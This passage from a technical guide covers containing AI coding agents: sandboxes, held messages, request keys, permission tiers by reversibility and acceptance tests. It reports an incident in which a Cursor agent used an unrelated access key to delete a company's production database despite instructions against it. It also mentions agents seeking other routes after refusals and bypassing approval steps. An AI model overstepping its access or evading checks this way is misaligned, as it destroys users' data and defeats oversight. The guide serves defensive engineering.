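| Editor settings such as `.vscode/tasks.json` | Opening the project in the editor | The user's machine |
| Test-server settings such as `.github/workflows` | Pushing changes to the shared repository | A server that may hold secrets |

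The files in the table can run during review, whereas ordinary source code usually runs after it. Opening the project to read the agent's changes may start a task that the agent added, and committing the approved changes may run the agent's hook.

Pushing from a direct mount also bypasses the approval that GitHub requires before it runs automated checks on Copilot's changes, because GitHub treats a push from the user's account as the user's own work.

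Docker advises users to inspect these files before they commit, build or open the project. `git diff` isn't enough for this. It never shows hooks, so Docker recommends listing the hooks directory separately. By default it also leaves out new files that nobody has added to Git, which could include a `.vscode/tasks.json`. And because `.git/config` can name a program for Git to run when it compares files, `git diff` could run a program the agent planted. It is safer for the harness to compare the directory with the pinned revision using its own program.

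A private clone solves part of the problem. Fetching commits from the clone doesn't transfer its Git hooks or local settings, so they disappear when the harness deletes the clone. Changes to build files, test-server settings and any editor settings the project tracks do arrive with the commits. The harness should keep a list of these files and refuse changes to them unless the subtask was about them. If a change is necessary, a person should read it separately, because one altered line in a `Makefile` is easy to miss among dozens of edits to date functions.

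This check is necessary even when the write set is narrow. In the date upgrade, the agent could add a `conftest.py` file to `tests/dates`, and the developer's next test run would execute it.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this account:

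1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk, at the cloud provider Railway.
3. It looked for an access key and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this key to add and remove web domains.
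4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database. Railway asked for no confirmation.
5. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The whole deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but this mistake is plausible. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in it showed which environment the volume belonged to.

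### What PocketOS got back

Reports disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. In his first post, written more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane said that the newest usable backup was three months old. PocketOS had restored it and was reconstructing later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Techzine reports that the company couldn't fully recover the data from those months, and *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the loss as permanent.

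Both articles match Crane's first post, but about two days after the deletion he announced that Railway had recovered the data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes him as saying the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive found out, and the chief executive gave the same figure. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab also says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the recovery was apparently complete.

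The evidence for a full recovery is mainly the two companies' own statements. However, Crane had criticised Railway harshly and contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to hide a remaining loss. PocketOS probably recovered everything, after two days in which its customers had to do emergency work by hand.

Restoring a database also doesn't restore the systems connected to it. While PocketOS was running on the old backup, the payment service Stripe was still billing newer customers whose accounts weren't in that backup.

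Other companies can't count on a similar rescue. Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters such as hardware failures, even for customers who haven't set up their own. But when persone950 asked in *Database Recovery* for help with a production database that somebody had accidentally deleted, Railway's support bot replied that the company doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions.

### Which measures would have helped

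Some common protections would have made no difference at PocketOS:

| Measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Discardable workspace | None, because the volume was at Railway |
| Instructions against destructive actions | None, because the agent had such instructions and acted anyway |
| Limit on reading | Would have hidden the key, which the task didn't need |
| List of permitted addresses | None if the task needed Railway, since one address serves staging and production |
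| Key that can only change domains | Would have made Railway refuse the request |
| Approval through a separate channel | Would have stopped the deletion if the person noticed the mistake |
| Delayed deletion | Would have let PocketOS undo the deletion |
| Backup at another provider | Would have shortened the outage |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether keys can be limited. Crane writes that Railway's keys can't be limited at all, whereas Abdelwahab says that users can limit a key to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's key had access to the whole account. These limits restrict where a key works but not what it can do there, so a key limited to the production project and intended only for managing domains could still have deleted the production volume. Crane's demand for keys that allow only certain operations is therefore reasonable even if Abdelwahab is right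 about the existing options.

Crane also wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, wouldn't achieve this, because an agent that can send the request can also send the name. A code sent to a person's phone would work better, as long as the agent can't read that person's messages.

Delayed deletion is the most dependable of these measures because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the mistake. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, which programs use, deleted them immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to the API and to backups. The application is still down until someone reverses the deletion, and someone has to notice before the delay ends. Crane noticed within ten minutes, but an archive that people open once a year could be gone for good before anyone notices.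 The agent's key also must not allow it to skip the delay.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own connection for AI tools, which avoids long-lived keys on disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. These are improvements, but an agent using this connection can still run a predefined deletion tool on the wrong volume, so he goes too far in claiming that it can't go rogue because it has only predefined tools.

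### Effects that escaped containment on one platform

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes less dramatic external effects. It covers 147 failures on a platform where agents write, test and repair software from a set of requirements. The platform's builders logged each failure when they diagnosed it, and in most cases confirmed the cause by undoing the fix and reproducing the failure.

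The study covers a single system, and the people who built it diagnosed all the failures. They also tended to log the ones they found interesting. The study is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often.

The platform confines file changes much as the date upgrade does. Agents work in a copy-on-write overlay, and the platform does not commit changes outside a declared write set. The agents have only seven tools and no shell. Shaikh and colleagues report that this worked for files, since no crashed or repeated subtask committed anything twice.

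Reverting the workspace didn't clear a log in which one service recorded its events. The builders had deliberately put the log outside the workspace, because the check that keeps the workspace clean would otherwise have reverted it. Nothing else cleared the log either, so a test that expected exactly one event found three, including events from earlier runs. The service's code was correct, so no change to it could make the test pass.

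The log grew to 21 events over four hours and six runs of the check. The paper also says that each run published exactly three events, which would make 18, so its counts don't match. The builders had suspected the service of publishing events twice, but withdrew that diagnosis after measuring its output. They found the real cause when they noticed that this test program, unlike another, didn't empty its log before every test.

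Four other kinds of effect also escaped the overlay. Shaikh and colleagues only list them, but the likely consequences of a retry are easy to work out, and most have a simple remedy:

| Effect | What a retry can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and installing packages | Install a different version | Pin an installed bundle |
| Database writes | Add the same rows again | Start a new test database for each attempt |
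| Programs that run automatically after the agent writes a file | Repeat whatever they do | Run them inside the sandbox |
| Calls to the model's provider | Pay for the same work again | Record spending outside the sandbox and set a limit |

The paper describes the model calls as the most expensive of these effects and the hardest to see. Money spent on them can't be recovered, so a limit is the best available protection.

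An agent with a shell could cause many more kinds of effects than these agents could with their seven tools. For such an agent, it is better to list the places the sandbox can reach than to list the tools, and then to check which of those places would still hold the agent's changes after the harness deletes the workspace.

### Giving the subtask a test copy of a service

An agent can often work on a copy of the real service. If the date upgrade must convert dates in a booking database, the harness can start a database inside the sandbox and fill it with sample bookings. It can also start a mail server that stores messages instead of delivering them. Deleting the sandbox deletes both the converted bookings and the messages.

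The copy needs its own credentials, and the agent shouldn't be able to find any others. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but that didn't help once the agent had a key that worked in production. Each attempt also needs a new copy. Otherwise a retry may fail because of what an earlier attempt left behind, as it did with the event log.

A copy is useful only if it behaves like the real service. Shaikh and colleagues found three faults only when the platform started the whole generated application and visited it as a browser would. One was a menu that linked to pages that didn't exist, although the application had built without errors. Even a complete copy with sample data may not reveal that a conversion takes six hours on the real database or fails on a booking from 1998. Copying the production data would help, but it would also bring customers' personal data into the sandbox.

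### Holding messages until the commit

A test copy can't deliver a real message. If the subtask is to tell customers about the new date format, the agent can write the email to an `outbox` directory in its workspace, and the harness can send it after the commit. If the orchestrator discards the work, it discards the unsent email too. This applies Gray's rule for "real" actions to a subtask.

Holding the message also lets the reviewer see the exact text and the list of recipients, which are better to approve than a command. The reviewer can then check that the email describes the version the orchestrator is about to accept.

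Railway's dashboard does this for infrastructure. It collects changes such as adding a service or removing a database, shows them as a list of differences, and applies them only when the user deploys. The agent at PocketOS bypassed this step by sending its request directly to the API. An outbox likewise protects against mistakes only if the sandbox has no other way to send messages.

Some tasks need a reply before they can continue. For example, an agent has to know whether a meeting room was booked before it can write the invitation. The orchestrator can split this job so that one subtask prepares the booking request, the harness sends it after approval, and the reply becomes a pinned input for the subtask that writes the invitation. Splitting gets tedious when a job needs dozens of exchanges, so a test copy is more practical for those jobs.

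A held message can also become outdated. If the email waits three days for approval and somebody postpones the release, the harness should ask for a new review rather than send it.

### Making a repeated request harmless

Even if the harness holds messages before sending them, a crash can still cause a message to be duplicated or lost. If the harness crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, it can't tell after restarting whether to send the message again.

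A request key, usually called an idempotency key, is a unique label that the sender attaches to a request to make it safe to retry. The receiving service stores the label, and if it receives another request with the same label, it returns the earlier result without repeating the action.

Suppose a subtask publishes an event announcing a new release, and the receiving service emails 300 customers for each event it accepts. The sandbox crashes after the subtask sends the event but before the reply arrives, so the harness starts a second attempt.

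| Step | Without a request key | With the key `release-2.8-announcement` |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt sends the event | The service accepts it and sends 300 emails | The service stores the key with the event and sends 300 emails |
| The sandbox crashes | The harness doesn't know whether the event arrived | The harness doesn't know whether the event arrived |
| The harness deletes the workspace | The event remains at the service | The event and its key remain at the service |
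| The second attempt sends the event | The service accepts it as new and sends 300 more emails | The service recognises the key and returns the first result |
| Total | 2 events, 600 emails | 1 event, 300 emails |

If the crash had happened before the subtask sent the event, the second attempt would have sent it for the first time. With a key, the total would again be one event and 300 emails, so the harness doesn't have to determine when the crash happened.

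The key works only under certain conditions:

- **Every attempt uses the same key.** The orchestrator should choose it before the first attempt and keep it outside the sandbox, and the harness should attach it. If each attempt invents its own key, the service can't recognise the repeat.
- **The key doesn't depend on the wording.** A second agent may describe the release differently, so a digest of its message would be a new key.
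- **The service stores the key and the event in one step.** If it crashes after accepting the event but before storing the key, it will accept the retry as new.
- **The service keeps the key long enough.** A retry next week needs a key that the service hasn't deleted by then.

The service should also report success when it recognises a repeat. Shaikh and colleagues found that their platform treated a blocked duplicate as a fatal failure, just like a subtask that had stopped making progress, even though the block meant the protection had worked.

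Their platform uses such keys for one kind of action, starting a repair after a failure. Before each repair, it writes a database record whose key combines the failure, the repair strategy, the strategy's version and the budget. The database rejects a second record with the same key, so the platform can't start the same repair twice. After a restart, the platform also cleans up records left by repairs that a crash interrupted, because those records could block new repairs.

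The builders had to list this kind of action in advance, and nobody had listed the event log. Shaikh and colleagues argue that this will keep happening, because an agent chooses its actions while it runs and a programmer can't attach a key to an action nobody expected. They propose a ledger that would identify repeated effects by their content instead, but they haven't built it. Such a ledger could miss a repeat that the agent words differently, and it could block actions that are identical on purpose, such as two orders for the same book from the same customer.

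A more practical solution is to limit the sandbox's outside effects to a predefined list. The harness can give the agent a tool that announces a release and adds the key automatically, and can block all other connections to the event service. An agent that needs any other outside effect has to report it to the orchestrator. This loses some flexibility, but only for actions that reach outside the sandbox.

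Request keys work only if the receiving service supports them. Ordinary email doesn't, so the harness can only check its own records before sending again. A key also can't correct a bad message. If the first attempt announced the wrong version, a retry with the same key would leave the wrong announcement in place.

### Compensating for an action

A compensating action makes up for something that can't be undone directly. A company can refund a mistaken payment, cancel a booking or send customers a corrected email. If a job has several steps, the harness should normally compensate for them in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

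Compensation rarely restores the original state. A customer who receives a correction has still read the first email and may have acted on it. If a subtask publishes a faulty package to npm, the team has to publish a new version, and projects that pinned the faulty one will keep using it until someone updates them. A deleted database has no compensating action unless a copy exists.

The orchestrator should therefore record the compensating action before the subtask starts. If nobody can think of one, the subtask shouldn't perform the original action without approval. The compensating action can fail or run twice like any other request, so it needs its own request key. Without one, a retry could refund the same payment twice.

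### Permissions based on reversibility

These measures take effort, and asking a person about every action would soon produce careless approvals. It makes more sense to set permissions by how hard an action is to reverse:

| What happens if the action is wrong | Examples | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| The harness can discard it | Editing the workspace, changing a test database | The agent can act freely |
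| Someone can undo it for a known time | Deleting a volume that the provider keeps for 48 hours | The agent can act with a narrow credential, and the harness notifies a person |
| Someone can only compensate for it | Sending an email, publishing a package | The harness acts after the commit, with a request key where the service supports one |
| Nobody can repair it | Erasing the only copy of data, revealing a secret | The agent has no credential for it, and a person approves each case or does it by hand |

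The tier depends on both the action and how the agent performs it. Before Railway changed its API, deleting a volume through the dashboard belonged in the second row, while deleting it through the API belonged in the last. The tier also depends on how many people the action affects. An email to one colleague may not need a review, but the same email to 300 customers does.

Requests that only read data can also belong in the last row, because a web address can carry a secret to whoever runs the server. An installation that restricts only writes would not prevent such a leak.

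For actions in the last row, the approval request should describe the effect rather than the command. At PocketOS, a useful request would have included the facts that the volume held the production database and that deleting it would also delete its backups. The harness should get these facts from the provider, not the agent, which may have guessed them. The approval should apply only to that request and expire soon afterwards, or the agent could use it later for a different volume.

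An action belongs in the second row only if the undo works in practice, so someone should test the undo before an agent depends on it. For database backups, Railway's documentation recommends restoring one into a scratch database on a schedule, comparing the number of rows in each table with production, and timing the restoration.

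## Testing the containment and keeping it from blocking correct work

Containment can also fail by rejecting or destroying good work. This wastes time and money, and people who run into it too often switch the protection off. Anyone who sets up containment should therefore test both that it stops harmful actions and that it lets ordinary work through.

### Twelve cases of blocked work

Of the 147 failures that Shaikh and colleagues logged on their software-building platform, twelve happened because the platform's own rules blocked correct work. In the most wasteful case, the platform misdiagnosed a fault and let the agent read and write only the files it had identified as the cause. The defect was in a different file. The agent used 107 turns without an accepted write, and the platform lost that component of the application.

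| What the platform did | Cost |
|---|---|
| Limited a repair to the wrong files | 107 turns, no accepted writes, component lost |
| Rejected a coding pattern from a framework's own documentation | 16 rejected writes in four services |
| Failed to recognise code it had generated itself, and concluded that test data was missing | Three corrections, two rounds with a stronger model, component lost |
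| Checked an agent's quotations against only one of the files it had shown the agent | Three genuine quotations refused |
| Accepted an agent's appeal but applied it to the wrong file | Component lost despite a correct diagnosis |
| Measured progress by a value that never changed | Run fell from six finished components to three |
| Sent a failure to every component with a related test | Five components reopened for a fault in two, and three of them broke working code |
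| Tested services with a type of login they didn't use | Six repair loops in about an hour |
| Demanded records that the chosen mode never produces | A run that had passed every check failed |
| Demanded test data belonging to every dependency | 11 impossible requirements, repair budget used up |
| Didn't tell the agent about some default tool settings | Six corrections in one case and eight in another |
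| Mistook an empty file from a test program for an unauthorised change | The same error until the platform gave up |

The last case could easily happen in the date upgrade. By default, pytest creates a `.pytest_cache` directory in the project's root, and that directory is outside the declared write set. The closing check would then reject every result, even correct ones. The harness can avoid this by sending the cache to a scratch directory outside the workspace, which is safer than making the check ignore certain files.

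In the case about measuring progress, a limit meant to stop stalled agents also stopped a repair that was making progress. The platform needed such a limit. One agent had made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes, and a person had to stop it because every call succeeded and no error limit applied. But for some repairs, the platform measured progress by the name of the failing check, which stays the same whether the agent has fixed four defects or none. One component had gone from crashing at the start of its tests to five failures and then to two when the platform stopped the repair as stalled. Comparing the lists of failing tests would have shown the improvement.

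The builders later relaxed the limit on repairs. After refusing an agent a file in its own component twice, the platform now grants the next request. This happened five times in one run. The rule is reasonable when the limit is based on a guess about where the fault is, but it wouldn't suit a declared write set, because an agent could widen its permissions by asking repeatedly.

This platform enforces more rules than most, so other systems probably block good work less often.

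### Success and interruptions on 112 routine tasks

Zhong and colleagues measured how much various harnesses interfere with ordinary work. Each of their 112 tasks asked for one file operation, such as reading, moving or deleting a file. Some files were inside the project, some outside it, and some behind symbolic links. A program played the user, approving every request and choosing "don't ask again" wherever it could.

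| Harness | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.9 | 2.2 |

Gemini CLI did worst because its built-in policy usually blocked access outside the project. It completed 92% of the tasks inside the project and 55% of those outside.

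Codex completed every task and interrupted the user as rarely as YoloFS did, but it needed more tool calls. Each command that fails in its sandbox has to run again outside it after the user approves, so a task that needs one call takes two. Codex averaged 2.1 tool calls on tasks involving files outside the project.

Rerunning a command can also cause errors. If a script adds a line to a project file and then fails because it can't write to a file elsewhere, the second run adds the line again. YoloFS avoids this by pausing the command when it tries to open the protected file and letting it continue if the user agrees.

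YoloFS and Codex also differ in what "don't ask again" covers. YoloFS saves the decision for a path, so it applies to any command that uses that path. Codex saves it for a command pattern. Its commands were up to 330 characters long, so the pattern was often either too broad to be safe or too specific to match later commands.

The comparison between Claude Code with and without YoloFS is the most reliable because both used the same model. The other harnesses used different models or different tools, so containment may not explain all of the differences. The simulated user approved everything, so the results show how often each harness obstructs a task but not whether its approval prompts prevent harm.

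### How repeated blocks lead people to switch protection off

Zhong and colleagues also found 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't fit the work. In one, Codex's sandbox on macOS blocked common test programs. In another, it blocked the graphics processor, which machine-learning work needs. In a third, Claude Code's sandbox blocked `git push` even though the user had tried to exempt that command. In all three reports, users had to switch off the whole sandbox to do one ordinary task.

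If someone turns off a protection for one task, it may still be off during the next. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could delete some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Anthropic doesn't report why, and these users may not all have chosen it out of frustration. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have decided to supervise the work instead of approving each step. Supervision works when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, but a deletion that takes a second is finished before anyone can interrupt it.

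A sandbox can reduce the number of permission requests, since the harness doesn't have to ask about actions the sandbox already confines. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer requests in Claude Code, but points out that this is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Anthropic acknowledges that each new capability needs its own configuration, so the setup takes continuing work.

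Whoever maintains the sandbox should therefore make small exceptions easy to grant. If one subtask needs the graphics processor, the orchestrator can give it access to that device and leave the other limits in place. The orchestrator should end each exception when its subtask finishes.

Refusal messages should also include the blocked path or address and the rule that blocked it. Otherwise the agent may waste time trying other ways to do the same thing, and *Let the Agent Do It?* describes such attempts as normal behaviour after a refusal. Claude Code's automatic filter goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An unattended subtask should stop at that point and report what it needs, which would have ended the 107-turn repair much earlier.

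### Telling a bad change from an unreliable test

A flaky test can pass and fail on the same code, so it may reject good work or accept bad work by chance. Reading the test often doesn't reveal the problem. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 tests of whole applications that had both passed and failed on the same version. The test code and log were enough to find a cause for 42%, and the rest needed more evidence from running the tests.

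Tests written by agents may be flaky more often than tests written by people. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic analysis flagged them as potentially flaky about 1.4 times as often, mainly because they used unpredictable values and accessed files. But the analysis used only the code, which the other paper found predicts flakiness poorly.

A common response to a failed test is to rerun it and accept a pass. This is risky if the change itself makes the test inconsistent. Suppose the date upgrade introduces a bug that makes a test fail half the time. The chance of at least one pass in three attempts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so the harness would usually accept the bug.

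The platform that Shaikh and colleagues describe records each result under three digests: one for the workspace, one for the environment in which the check ran, and one for the check itself. If two results with the same three digests differ, the platform sets the evidence aside instead of trying again for a better answer. Here is how this would work for the date upgrade, with invented digests:

| Run | Workspace | Environment | Check | Result | What follows |
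|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6ac2 | 77c2 | b81d | Fail | – |
| 2 | 6ac2 | 77c2 | b81d | Pass | Set runs 1 and 2 aside |
| 3 | f093 | 77c2 | b81d | Pass | New code, so compare it only with later runs of the same code |
| 4 | f093 | 77c2 | 40fe | Fail | New check, so this doesn't contradict run 3 |

Evidence the harness has set aside counts neither for nor against the change. The harness should keep the workspace and run the check several times on the original code as well. If the original code also gives mixed results, the check was already unreliable and someone should repair it. If only the changed code does, the change probably introduced the problem, and the orchestrator shouldn't accept the change until someone finds the cause.

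Two matching results don't prove a test is reliable. If a test fails 10% of the time, two runs will disagree only 18% of the time, and ten runs will all pass about 35% of the time.

The environment digest has to cover more than the container image. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran 1,929 stored tests of agents' patches. Only two gave mixed results when the researchers repeated them under the same conditions, but 23 consistently contradicted the result on record:

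- Seven differed because somebody had since revised the list of required tests. A digest of the check would reveal this.
- Nine differed because their tests needed a web page and the new runs had no network. The network rules therefore belong in the environment digest.
- Seven had no known cause, and the disagreement disappeared on a second computer. It is worth recording which machine ran the test.

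Rebuilding the container images changed the majority result in another 16 cases.

A test that adds a month to today's date may pass on the 28th and fail on the 31st. The harness should give date-dependent tests a fixed date and include that date in the environment digest.

### An acceptance procedure

The seven tests below check the containment. A script should run them instead of the agent, since a model might decline to do something harmful and leave the sandbox untested. The tests should use disposable copies of the project and any outside services, because a test that goes wrong may do real damage.

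| Test | How to do it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a pinned input | Try to edit, delete and rename a file in `/inputs/testdata` | Every attempt fails with "Read-only file system", and the dataset's digest is the same |
| Change a path outside the write set | Edit the release script along with a file in `src/dates` | The closing check names the script and refuses the whole result |
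| Leave a process running | Start a background program that rewrites `format.py` every second, then end the task | The harness stops the program before it lists the changes, and two digests taken ten seconds apart match |
| Interrupt a commit | Stop the harness at several points while it applies a change to many files | After recovery, the parent's files match the complete old version or the complete new one |
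| Discard the changes | Edit, delete and create files, make a git commit, then discard | The parent's digest is the same as before, and no branch or process remains |
| Retry after an external effect | Send an event to a test service, stop the sandbox before the reply arrives, then retry | The service has one event, and the retry receives the first result |
| Run known-good work | Submit several different solutions that people have already accepted | All of them pass without a bypass |

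In the first test, the exact error message matters because some errors don't show that the mount is read-only. "No such file" means that the script used the wrong path, and "Permission denied" may mean that file permissions stopped the write.

In the second test, the script's edit may succeed because the workspace is a private copy, but the harness must reject the result at the end.

Stopping the harness program simulates a software crash but not a power cut, because the operating system can still write pending data to disk. To simulate a power cut, the tester should run the harness in a virtual machine and switch the machine off without first shutting down its operating system.

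Comparing digests after a discard checks only the files the digests include, so the tester should also look for leftover branches, stashed changes, hooks, packages in shared caches and running processes. When the next workspace starts, its digests should match those in the manifest exactly.

### Known-good work that differs from the expected solution

Checking that one correct solution passes isn't enough, because the sandbox may still block others. For 11 tasks in which the reference solution changed a package's version, Ding and colleagues built an offline package store from the packages each reference solution needed. All 11 reference solutions passed, but six of 15 other accepted solutions failed because they needed versions that weren't in the store. All six passed once the researchers added those versions.

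The researchers chose these tasks because they expected trouble, so six out of 15 isn't a typical rate. In their main study, a different offline setting rejected none of the 59 patches it could have affected. But the same problem could occur in the date upgrade. If the agent finds a bug in version 4.2.0 of the library and switches to 4.2.1, final tests that run offline with only 4.2.0 installed will reject a correct repair. The harness should run those tests with the packages the agent used, if they are on the approved list.

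The number of known-good examples determines how much a clean result proves. If the containment wrongly rejects a share *p* of good work, the chance that *n* independent examples all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the sandbox rejects none of 20 correct examples, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 14%. With 59 examples it could be as high as 5%, and getting that upper limit below 3% takes 99. Twenty variations on the date upgrade would be much weaker evidence than 20 independent examples, because they all depend on the same packages and rules.

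A few known-good examples are still worth running often, for instance after a change to the container image or a network rule. The platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied tests 13 of its rules at every start, which takes about 36 milliseconds. If a rule rejects its known-good example, the platform does not start. Each example should first pass several times without the containment, or a flaky test may look like a wrongful block.

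### Checking that a guard can fail

A guard is any rule that refuses an action or a result. If a guard has never refused anything, either nothing has gone wrong so far or the guard doesn't work. So the platform's builders deliberately introduce the fault each guard should catch and check that it responds. They deleted two guards that no deliberate fault could trigger, because passing such a guard isn't evidence of anything.

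The tester should check that the acceptance tests can fail. After the first test passes, the tester should mount the inputs as writable and run it again. If it still passes, it is probably checking the wrong directory.

Deleting a guard because it never triggered can be premature if another guard stops the fault first. For example, the closing check may never run into a changed input because the read-only mount prevents the change. To test the closing check by itself, the tester can turn off the mount's protection in a disposable installation and change an input. If the check doesn't detect the change, it needs repair or removal.

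### What to measure in use

Acceptance tests cover the problems that somebody thought of. Once the containment is in regular use, four measures help to find the others:

- **Wrongly accepted changes.** The orchestrator can count the commits that people later reverse or repair, and use the closing records to see which check missed the problem. This count comes late and omits mistakes that nobody has found. Submitting a known bad change from time to time gives an earlier warning, as long as the harness can't actually commit it.
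- **Wrongly discarded work.** Nobody complains about a good result they never saw, so someone has to review a random sample of discarded workspaces. In the earlier example with 200 subtasks, 30 of the 106 discarded results were good, or 28%.
- **Time per run.** It helps to record separately how long a run spends on the model, on commands and on the containment, including refused calls and waiting for approval. The slowest runs deserve a closer look, since an average can hide a repair that spent 107 turns getting nowhere.
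- **Requests to bypass.** Each record should include the blocked path or address and the reason for the request. If many subtasks ask for the same thing, an input is probably missing or a rule is wrong.

Bypass requests can drop because people have switched the protection off and no longer need to ask, so the number of unprotected runs should appear next to the number of requests.

The number of refusals is also hard to interpret by itself. Anthropic reports that its filter blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and presents this as evidence that the filter works without slowing people down. But the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmful. Someone would have to review a sample to find out.

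All four measures need checking whenever a rule changes. A stricter rule may reduce bad commits but also discard more good work, and a looser one may save time because it has stopped catching mistakes.
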